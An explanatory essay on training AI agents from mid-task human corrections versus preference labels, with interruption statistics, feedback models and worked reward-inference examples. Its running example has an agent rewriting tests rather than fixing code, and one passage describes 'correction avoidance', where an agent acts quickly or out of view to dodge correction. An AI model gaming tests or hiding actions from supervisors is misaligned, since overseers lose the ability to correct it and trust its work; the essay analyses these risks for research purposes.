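# Mid-task human corrections as a source of alignment signal for agents

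## What a mid-task correction is and how it differs from a preference label

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. An intervention is any human act that stops, redirects or takes over a running agent. A mid-task correction is an intervention in which the person tells or shows the agent what to do instead. For example, a programmer makes a correction by stopping a coding agent that is changing the wrong file and naming the right one. Logs of everyday agent use contain many corrections, and AI developers would like to train on them because each holds some evidence about what the person wanted. The best-established way of training on human judgement uses preference labels, each of which is a judgement that one finished output or attempt is better than another.

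### The agent loop and how preference labels train a model

A language model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it call tools. The model reads the task and picks an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before picking its next action. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, this loop mixes gathering context, acting, and verifying the results. Given a request to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the suite again. Larger tasks take dozens of actions.

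Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has useful terms for describing this. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Here the policy is the trained model, and the state is roughly everything that has happened in the session so far, plus the condition of the files. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward. For much of the work people give to agents, nobody can write such a function. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second model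 that learns from human feedback to estimate the reward.

In most language-model training, that feedback consists of preference labels. Developers sample two outputs for the same request and ask a person which is better. They repeat this over many requests and train the reward model to score the chosen outputs higher. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide training on many more outputs that no person has read. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Metz and colleagues observe that comparisons dominate RLHF so much that people often use the name as if it meant only learning from preferences.

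### Forms of intervention

The simplest intervention is a bare stop, in which the user halts the agent without explanation. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running action and leaves the agent waiting. The user may have objected to something, lost patience, or already had what they needed. A bare stop does not show which of these happened and offers no alternative action, so it is not a correction.

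A redirect in words does offer one. The user can type it after a stop or while the agent is still working. In the second case, Claude Code delivers the message as soon as the running tool calls finish, so the agent can adjust before its next step.

Refused permission works differently, because the agent has to propose the action before carrying it out. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Anthropic's developer documentation lists answers besides a plain yes or no: block the action and explain why, block it and suggest an alternative, or approve it with changes. The agent sees the message that comes with a refusal. An approval with changes is particularly informative, because the log then holds both the agent's proposed action and the person's replacement for it in the same state. Human refusals are probably becoming a smaller part of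 the record, though, because interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code normally start in an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. Anyone who mines such logs for human feedback has to separate the classifier's blocks from the user's.

In a human takeover, the person does part of the task. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that the user can take control of when the agent is stuck and asks for help, or whenever the user wants to. A takeover can show the right action in full detail if somebody records it, but often nobody does, for good reasons. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a since-withdrawn product, the system took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which helped to protect passwords. A log made that way can show the page before and after the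 takeover, but not what the person did in between.

Users also give a great deal of feedback after the agent has stopped on its own but before the whole task is finished. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. After-turn pushback is a complaint or correction that the user sends once the turn is over. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 logged coding sessions from open-source developers, counts this pushback separately from interruptions and reports that it is about ten times as common. It sorts pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In its examples, one user points out a data field that the agent overlooked, another reverts the agent's committed work and asks for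 a different approach, and a third replies to the agent's claim of a successful fix with a screenshot showing the feature still broken.

The distinction matters because pushback responds to a result, while an interruption responds to a course of action that has not yet produced one. It also affects data quality, since interruptions are easy to find because the coding tool logs them, while pushback looks like any other message. Baumann and colleagues relied on language models to classify pushback.

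Some interruptions fall between a bare stop and a correction. In a session that Baumann and colleagues reproduce, a user asked an agent to update a README file. The agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. The repetition added no new instruction, but its timing showed that the request had never covered the installation commands.

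### The failing test suite

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test suite pass. The fault lies in a parser, the part of the program that turns raw text into structured data. Over thirteen steps, the agent runs the suite and reads the errors, the parser and the test files. At step 14, it starts changing the expected results in the tests to match the faulty parser's output. The programmer interrupts: "leave the tests alone, fix the parser".

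Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine and takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so someone with access to such a log could reconstruct the situation at step 14 fairly closely. The log would contain the state, the action the agent had begun, the user's interruption and the user's sentence. "Leave the tests alone" is mainly an evaluative signal, meaning feedback on how good an action was, although it also limits later actions. "Fix the parser" is a directive signal, meaning feedback on how the action should have been different. Metz and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between evaluative and instructive feedback, and they count verbal corrections as instructive.

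Now suppose that nobody interrupts, and the developer instead samples two finished patches for a reviewer to compare. Patch A rewrites the tests, patch B repairs the parser, and the suite passes with either. The reviewer picks B. The training data records only that B is better than A, which is at most one bit of information about two long trajectories. Patch B may also be shorter or have clearer comments, and the label fits those explanations equally well. The reward model needs many other comparisons before it can tell that the reviewer chose B because A rewrote the tests. If both sampled patches rewrite the tests, the reviewer can only choose the less objectionable one, and the label doesn't record that the reviewer would have preferred a parser fix to either. A hurried reviewer who checks only whether the suite passes might well choose A over B.

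### The differences one by one

| | Mid-task correction | Preference label |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the trajectory it points | One step or a short stretch, usually recent | The whole output or trajectory |
| Who chooses when to give it | The user | Whoever runs the data collection |
| Whether it supplies an alternative | Yes, though often a partial one | Only the other item in the pair |
| Whether the rejected course runs to its end | Usually not | Yes |
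| How the judged agent can influence it | By what it does while the user watches, and by when it does it | By the content of the finished output |

The table simplifies a little, since researchers can ask for comparisons of short segments as well as whole trajectories, and corrections locate errors less precisely than they seem to. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes the difficulty as one of credit assignment, because human feedback always comes after the action it concerns and may refer to a single state or a whole sequence of them. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), a robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while human reactions lag by about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so a button press could refer to a decision anywhere from 6 to 24 steps back. Coding agents act more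 slowly but have a similar problem. The edit at step 14 may follow from a plan the model formed at step 11, and a developer who penalises only the edit leaves the plan uncorrected.

Because users choose when to correct an agent, their corrections are a biased sample of its mistakes. With preference labels, the developer draws the items from a known distribution and gets a judgement on every one. In Metz and colleagues' formalisation, the targets of corrections instead come from the human's own distribution, which the developer does not know. People correct what they notice while they are watching, and only when typing seems worth the trouble, so a log of corrections will overrepresent conspicuous mistakes relative to subtle ones. Metz and colleagues add that when a person could have given feedback and did not, the silence can be read as agreement. For the first thirteen steps of the parser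 task, that reading is plausible if the user was following along but worthless if the user was away, and most logs do not record which was the case.

A correction such as "Fix the parser" can suggest an alternative that appears in neither of the patches sampled for a preference label. But the suggestion is less reliable because nobody has tried it when the user proposes it, and it doesn't specify how to repair the parser. A preferred patch is at least a complete piece of work that the reviewer could inspect and run.

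Preference labels have a larger advantage in completion, because a reviewer comparing two patches sees where both courses led. A user who interrupts at step 14 is predicting where one course was heading, and the interruption prevents the outcome that would have tested the prediction. Perhaps the tests were out of date, the parser was right, and two more steps would have made this obvious, but the record would look the same. More careful logging can't fix this weakness, because the rest of the trajectory never happened. The practical advantage of corrections is that they can provide data on actions nobody wants to complete for the sake of a label, such as deleting a database.

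The last row concerns the relation between the agent and its judge. A reviewer gives a preference label after the agent has finished. A policy can still learn to produce outputs that look better than they are, but it cannot affect whether the reviewer gives a label. A correction arrives during the trajectory, as another observation, and the agent's earlier actions affect whether it arrives. An agent that edits the tests slowly and in plain view will draw more corrections than one that makes the same edits in a single quick command. If training penalizes corrections, the agent can learn correction avoidance, which is behaviour that lowers the chance of being corrected without making the work better.

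### Feedback that depends on how the agent already behaves

Mid-task corrections and preference labels also differ in how people judge the agent's actions. Several early algorithms for learning from human feedback assumed that a person's reaction to an action reflects how good the action is, so the same action in the same state should earn the same feedback, whatever the agent had been doing before. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-independent. Feedback that also depends on how the agent usually behaves is policy-dependent.

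Earlier work had hinted that feedback depends on how well the learner is already doing, since trainers tended to give less of it as a learner improved, but they might just have been tired. To rule that out, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible while keeping off the green squares. After every move, the worker set a slider that ran from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) through zero (do nothing) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog followed a script and ignored the feedback. For the first two rounds, each worker's dog behaved badly (walking straight over the green squares), passably (taking a detour) or well (taking the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared the feedback on the first step of that round, when all the workers saw the same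 move.

Workers gave the move an average of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been good. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So people rewarded a mediocre move when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

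A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than what the agent usually does in that state.

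A version of the parser task with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose rewriting the tests is worth 0, patching the parser to handle only the failing cases is worth 5, and repairing the parser properly is worth 10. An agent that rewrites the tests nine times in ten and otherwise applies the narrow patch has V = 0.5, so the narrow patch has an advantage of 4.5. If the agent responds to feedback by applying the narrow patch nine times in ten and rewriting the tests otherwise, V rises to 4.5 and the patch's advantage falls to 0.5. Once the agent repairs the parser properly nine times in ten and otherwise applies the narrow patch, V is 9.5 and the patch's advantage is −4.5. A user who judged the patch by its advantage would have praised it, then stopped mentioning it, then interrupted it, even though it was worth 5 throughout.

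The dog experiment fits this formula only loosely. A dog that always takes the detour gains no advantage or disadvantage from taking it again, so feedback in that group should have been close to zero, but it was the most negative of the three. The workers seem to have judged the dog against both what it had been doing and what they wanted it to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the same approach to neural networks, emphasises the second standard, treating feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the trainer's desired policy. Under either standard, the slider rating depends on something besides the action itself. The workers were rating moves on a scale, and these results don't show that corrections in words behave identically. They probably share the tendency, though, since people rarely interrupt to object to a fault that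 the agent no longer has.

Treating relative feedback as a fixed reward can do real damage. MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario to show this with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that fits a reward function to the trainer's feedback and then picks the action with the highest predicted value. They trained a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to move forward near a cylinder. With both objects present the robot stayed still, as intended. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. One reward was less than the burst of rewards that the algorithm had come to associate with staying, so the praise lowered its estimate for staying until moving forward looked better. In the authors' own algorithm, COACH, feedback takes the place that an estimate of the advantage has in standard reinforcement learning:

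Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the size of the learning step and f is the feedback. Positive feedback of any size makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum when the feedback equals the advantage. Giving such feedback requires knowing the agent's policy, which real trainers have to guess from watching the agent.

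When a user interrupts an agent, they judge its action against their impression of how that agent normally behaves, and no log contains that impression. Preference labels largely avoid this problem because a reviewer compares two patches with each other, and both stay in the data. For corrections, the closest available substitute is a record of which version of the agent was running. Without that record, a developer who pools a year of corrections will find the same action both praised and criticized in the same situation, and a reward model trained on the pool may average those judgments into a neutral score.

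## How often people interrupt agents, and why

In each of the two largest sets of coding logs, people stop a running agent in roughly one turn in twenty. Sometimes they are correcting a mistake, and sometimes the agent is just slow or they already have what they need. Anyone who trains on these interruptions has to know which ones are corrections and who made them.

### Interruption rates in coding logs

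Anthropic analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users also checked fewer actions in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%.

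Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve actions one at a time, so they rarely need to stop one that is already running, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, and Claude Code at that time asked for manual approval by default, which pushed newcomers towards approving each action. That default has since changed, so new users today may well interrupt at a different rate.

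The higher rate among experienced users doesn't mean they were getting worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Baumann and colleagues find a similar interruption rate in SWE-chat, a public dataset. Its September 2026 version covers 589 users and has more than three times as many sessions as the first release in April. For comparison with Anthropic's figures, they looked only at Claude Code here. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%.

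The second figure is much less certain than the first, because it relies on labels from a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B. On 100 messages that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback at all. The 45.7% figure is about right if the model's mistakes cancel out, but the true rate would be nearer 25% if they were all false alarms. The model's instructions also count a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did something wrong in nearly half of all turns.

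Newer data cover agents that work for longer on their own. Nadi's *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by GitHub's Copilot agent. No human intervened in 58% of them, and when developers did intervene, the median was two rounds of exchange with the agent. By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own researchers, found at least one intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

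Some of these figures count turns and others count whole tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting each turn, independent of the other turns, a 14-turn task has about a 51% chance of at least one interruption.

### Reasons for stepping in

Anthropic had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions, each with its surrounding session, and group them by reason. The five groups Anthropic lists cover 68% of the sample. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what a developer would learn from each reason.

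| Why the user interrupted | Share | Evidence about the agent's last action |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often an error, sometimes a fact the agent had no way to know |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | A complaint about pace or scale, possibly caused by a slow command |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | None, or mildly favourable |
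| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | Little |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | The action may have been right when the agent took it |

Many interruptions are not signs of a bad action. In the last three rows, which make up 19% of the sample, the agent may have done nothing wrong. Even the first row mixes two situations that call for different training. An agent that edits the wrong file despite clear instructions should learn to read instructions more carefully, but an agent that lacked a fact about the company's servers could at most have learned to ask.

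Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied interventions in web browsing. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent that they could pause or take over from at any step. Ten were standard tasks from an existing benchmark, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten were of the participant's own choosing. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, holds 400 trajectories. People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in one of their own. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what those averages imply, so its counts are best treated as approximate.)

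Participants gave three kinds of reasons for stepping in. They fixed errors, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product or kept repeating an action that didn't work. They took over on web pages that the agent handled badly, such as those with captchas or awkward drop-down menus. They also sometimes took over early to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. When a user takes over to solve a captcha, developers learn what the agent can't do, but almost nothing new about what the user wanted.

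The remaining reason was a mismatch with the user's preferences. Sometimes the agent ignored a stated requirement, such as a price limit. In other cases the user had never stated the preference. Participants said they often left out details, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent doing something they didn't want. Interventions about unstated preferences are probably the most valuable for learning about intent, because they contain information missing from the original request. But they are poor evidence that the agent made a mistake, since its choice was consistent with its instructions.

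How people intervene depends heavily on the tool. Guo and colleagues define an intervention as a series of steps in which the human is in control, so their data include only takeovers. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each of their tasks with AI agents. Across 588 tasks, the most common kinds of human help were adding context or clarifying requirements (35.2%) and diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). People took over in only 0.7%. Because participants were asked about difficulties, the data leave out cases where someone stopped an agent that was doing fine.

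Many corrections also come before the agent has changed anything. In 14.7% of interrupted turns in SWE-chat, the last tool call before the interruption was the one that ends Claude Code's planning phase, which makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent just as it moves from planning to execution. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers steering even earlier, by revising plans with the agent, suggesting solutions, and writing constraints into prompts and settings. A programmer who begins with "fix the parser and don't touch the tests" may be responding to a failure in an earlier session, but the new session's log will contain no correction.

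### Four styles of supervision

Guo and colleagues found large differences between people. They described each participant by four numbers: how often the person intervened, how many steps the person took relative to the agent, how late in the task those steps came, and how often the person handed control back afterwards. They then sorted the participants into four groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

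Hands-off users let the agent do almost everything. Takeover users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users intervened often, also fairly late, and passed control back and forth with the agent. Collaborative users stepped in earlier, for short stretches, and consistently returned control to the agent.

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and twenty people are too few to show that these are natural types. The differences still matter for data collection. The Hands-off group produced no intervention events for the prediction experiment, so the researchers had to leave it out. The Takeover group supplied 11 of the 131 intervention steps, so nearly all the usable examples came from the other two groups. Takeover users also give the agent no chance to respond, so the record cannot show whether the agent would have understood the correction.

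### Predicting when a person will step in

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict interventions. At each step t, the model estimates

p(yₜ = 1 | oₜ, âₜ, τₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is 1 if the human intervenes, oₜ is the current web page, âₜ is the action the agent proposes, and τₜ₋₁ is the trajectory so far. The researchers fine-tuned two openly available models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251 others.

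The reported accuracy gains of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points are less impressive than they sound, because they are measured against the same models before fine-tuning, which performed very poorly. The larger model, Gemma 27B, went from 23.9% to 85.3%. Always predicting "no intervention" would also score 85.3%, because people intervened in only about 15% of the test steps.

The F1 score for interventions is more informative. It combines precision (the share of predicted interventions that happened) with recall (the share of actual interventions that the model predicted). The fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.302, compared with 0.264 before fine-tuning and 0.257 for a rule that predicts an intervention at every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model not trained on this data, scored 0.286. On a separate measure that rewards predicting the exact step and penalises earlier false alarms, Gemma scored 0.303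 out of 1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293. The test set had only about 37 interventions, so differences this small could easily be noise. Fine-tuning clearly taught the model that interventions are rare, but there is much less evidence that it learned when they happen.

The researchers also built a predictor into a browser agent, PlowPilot, which asked for the user's input only when it expected an intervention. Sixteen people rated it on six questions about effort, control, speed and fit with their preferences, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to a version. The new agent also asked for confirmation less often. People might have liked it just as much if it had asked equally rarely but at random moments, which the study did not test.

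### Do agents ask more often than people interrupt?

An agent can sometimes make a correction unnecessary by asking first. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that its questions increase faster than interruptions as tasks get more complex. Baumann and colleagues find the reverse. In their data, Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%. (Baumann and colleagues give 3.4% for questions on the dataset's website, which doesn't change the overall result.)

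The interruption rates are fairly close, so most of the disagreement must come from the number of questions, and the most likely cause is how each team defined a question. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets Claude Code present the user with a set of options. Agents in SWE-chat called this tool 8,601 times across about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 times per 100 prompts, which is close to the reported rate. If the researchers counted only these calls, they missed every question the agents asked in ordinary text at the end of a turn.

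Anthropic probably used a broader definition. It had Claude read completed turns and group the reasons for stopping. The largest group was offering a choice between approaches (35%). Others were gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and requesting missing credentials or access (12%), and an agent can do either of those without the question tool. A broad count could be too high, because a model reading transcripts may classify a polite closing question as a request for guidance.

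The populations differ too. Anthropic drew on 500,000 sessions from across its interactive user base. SWE-chat covers open-source developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. Baumann and colleagues classify the user in 39% of sessions as an "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and gives precise technical instructions, which leave an agent less to ask about. The median turn in SWE-chat is also shorter, at about 20 seconds compared with 45 in Anthropic's data, which may mean the requests are simpler.

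Model changes over time are a weaker explanation for the gap, because the rates in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. The dataset is public, so someone could apply a broader definition to the same sessions and see how much of the gap disappears.

Developers who use corrections for training also need to know how often the agent asked before acting, because asking affects how many corrections it gets. If one version of an agent asks whether it may edit the tests and the next edits them without asking, the second will get more corrections, even if both had the same mistaken plan. A developer who compares their correction rates without counting the questions will misjudge what changed between versions.

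### Whose corrections end up in the data

Frequent users are probably overrepresented in any log of corrections. They contribute more turns, and in Anthropic's data they also interrupt a larger share of those turns. A reward model trained on the pooled log would mostly learn what these people object to. A developer can reduce this problem by giving each user equal weight, but people who never correct the agent would still be missing from the log.

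Some of those people give up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices abandoned 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble, meaning that the session failed and produced no code, while the other groups abandoned 5 to 7%. The study can't show whether experts correct agents more often, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round. But it suggests that many of the worst failures for beginners end without the correction that would explain them.

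Public logs miss even more of these cases. SWE-chat collects sessions through the code that developers commit, so if someone throws away everything the agent did, the session may never enter the dataset. Its corrections therefore come disproportionately from work the user thought worth saving.

How often people push back also depends on the kind of work. When Baumann and colleagues sorted prompts by topic, work on user interfaces had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%. This may be because agents are worse at interface design, or because a misplaced button is much easier to notice than a flaw in how a program handles rare inputs. The log cannot separate the two explanations.

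### What silence can mean

When a user doesn't interrupt an agent, the silence is a sign of agreement only if the user is watching, and many users don't watch. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, and most reviewed the work after the agent finished. Others followed the individual steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and by mid-August 2026 their agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour, which is more than anyone can follow as it happens.

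People can also miss a problem when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read the code, test it or question the agent for as long as they liked. They still handed in 43 of 71 such tasks with the defect unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

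These were laboratory tasks with planted defects, so the 61% failure rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work. But participants sincerely approved code that didn't do what the task required, so a person's acceptance of code doesn't establish that it is correct.

Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. A lack of corrections is therefore better evidence that the agent's work is correct when the user knows the subject than when the user has merely used the agent a lot.

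Typing activity in logs is a poor measure of attention, because attentive users may type less. Participants who resolved a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the participants may have spent the pauses reading the code or thinking about the requirements. In an ordinary session log, the same pauses could also mean that the user had left the room.

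## How a correction can be read as evidence of what the user wants

Learning about a user's intent from a correction or a silence requires an assumption about how intent affects what people do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one that covers many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for something the agent would then do. They assume that people usually choose the option that leads to the best result by their own standards, but sometimes make mistakes. An agent that uses this assumption can infer a person's standards from their choices.

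### Feedback as a choice between trajectories

In this model, a reward function r represents the user's standards by giving a score to each whole trajectory ξ. The user picks an option c* from a set C. An option may be a sentence or a button press, which has no reward of its own, so a grounding function ψ maps each option to the trajectory it would lead to. The probability of the user's choice is then

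P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in C. The probability grows exponentially with the reward. If β is 1 and one option scores a point higher than another, the user is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably people choose well: at 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always choose the best option.

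The types of feedback differ in their options and groundings. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on offer:

P(ξ₁ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β · r(ξ₁)) + exp(β · r(ξ₂))]

Developers commonly use this formula to train reward models on preference labels.

The formula for a correction comes from robotics, where a person pushes a robot arm that is following a planned trajectory ξ_R. The push changes the arm's position at one moment by Δq, and the grounding spreads that change smoothly over the rest of the movement, using a matrix A that links neighbouring moments:

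P(Δq | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq′))

The sum covers every push Δq′ the person could have given. Nobody can list every sentence a programmer could have typed, so a simpler variant, which Jeon and colleagues call an "improvement", is more practical for coding agents. It has only two options, the agent's current course and the better one, so the formula is the same as for a comparison.

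Even this variant requires knowing the better course of action, which users often don't state. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from the public coding logs in SWE-chat and found that 135 pointed out a problem without stating the desired result. Its system therefore reads each correction together with the agent's work before and after it, and uses the revision as evidence of what the user was asking for. This evidence can be misleading, because the agent may have misunderstood the correction when it made the revision.

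For a stop, the options are stopping the agent and doing nothing:

P(stop | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_stop)) / [exp(β · r(ξ_stop)) + exp(β · r(ξ_R))]

Here ξ_stop follows the planned trajectory up to the stop and then stays in place until the end. The formula assumes that a user who stops the agent gives up the rest of the task. That is a large loss, so the stop is strong evidence that something bad was coming. But someone who stops a coding agent can type a new instruction a few seconds later. They lose little by stopping, so the stop is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

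Corrections in words must first be linked to behavior, which Jeon and colleagues do by mapping a sentence to all the trajectories consistent with it. A robot that never moves satisfies "Do not go into the water", but the choice model makes it unlikely that the person wanted this, because they could have told the robot to stay put. Similarly, an agent that quits obeys "leave the tests alone", but a programmer who wanted it to quit would probably have stopped it.

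### The test suite as a calculation

In the parser example, the programmer stopped the agent from rewriting the tests and told it to fix the parser. Suppose the agent considers three possible intents: the programmer wants the test suite to pass by any means, wants a fix to the parser only, or mainly wants to finish fast. Before the correction, the agent gives these intents probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

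The agent then has to estimate D, how much better the corrected course is than the current one, under each intent. If the user would accept any pass, D is −1, because repairing the parser is a less certain way to get one. If the user would accept only a parser fix, D is +2. If the user cares about speed and the two courses take about equally long, D is 0. These values are invented, but any agent that reasons this way needs some estimate of D for each intent.

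With two options, the choice formula simplifies to

P(correction | intent) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · D))

At β = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.88 and 0.50. The agent multiplies each by the prior probability of that intent to get about 0.13, 0.26 and 0.10, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1.

| Intent | Before | D | After a correction | After silence, user always watches | After silence, user watches 30% of the time |
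|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass by any means | 0.50 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Fix the parser only | 0.30 | +2 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Finish fast | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The correction makes "fix the parser only" the leading candidate, but a probability of 0.53 seems low when the programmer has asked for exactly that. One reason is that at β = 1, a programmer who would accept any pass still has a 27% chance of making this correction. Raising β to 3 increases the probability of "fix the parser only" to 0.71. No value of β can raise it above 0.75, because a programmer who only cares about speed has a 50% chance of making the correction at any β.

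The other reason is that the calculation leaves out everything else the programmer could have said. Suppose the programmer could also have said "just skip the failing tests", which is worth 1 point more than the current course if any pass will do, 2 points more if speed matters, and 1 point less if only a parser fix will do. The programmer didn't say this, even though it would have suited either of the other two intents better, so "fix the parser only" rises to 0.79.

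That conclusion is justified only if the programmer considered skipping the tests. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. Different kinds of mistake affect the inferred reward differently. Some are neither helpful nor harmful on average, but developers can't assume that theirs will be harmless.

Setting β too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the programmer had misread the agent's edit and would have accepted any pass, the true intent would have a probability of 0.27 at β = 1 but only 0.06 at β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues recommend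 estimating β separately for each type of feedback, since some types are harder to give than others. To do this in their experiments, they asked people for feedback towards a goal the researchers already knew. Without a good estimate, they advise erring on the low side.

A human author wrote the three intents in this example, but a working agent needs to generate its own. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to propose candidate intents in ordinary language and rate how well each one fits the conversation. These ratings replace the probabilities above. The researchers preferred ratings to the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, which often depend on irrelevant features such as typos and length.

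Their system, REVOIR, also uses these beliefs to decide whether to ask a question. For each intent the user might have, it simulates the answer or correction the user would give. It asks only if it expects asking to turn out better than acting now and perhaps being corrected. In a question-answering test with simulated users who could correct the agent with little effort, it often found that asking had no advantage.

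### What silence adds

Doing nothing is also one of the user's options, so the same model applies to silence. If the programmer is watching, the probability of silence under each intent is 1 minus the probability of a correction. Someone who wanted only a parser fix would have corrected the agent with 88% probability, so silence lowers the probability of that intent from 0.30 to 0.07.

If the programmer watches only 30% of the time, the calculation has to include the other 70%, when silence is certain whatever the intent:

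P(silence | intent) = 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − P(correction | intent))

This gives 0.92, 0.74 and 0.85. The values are so close together that the agent's beliefs hardly change.

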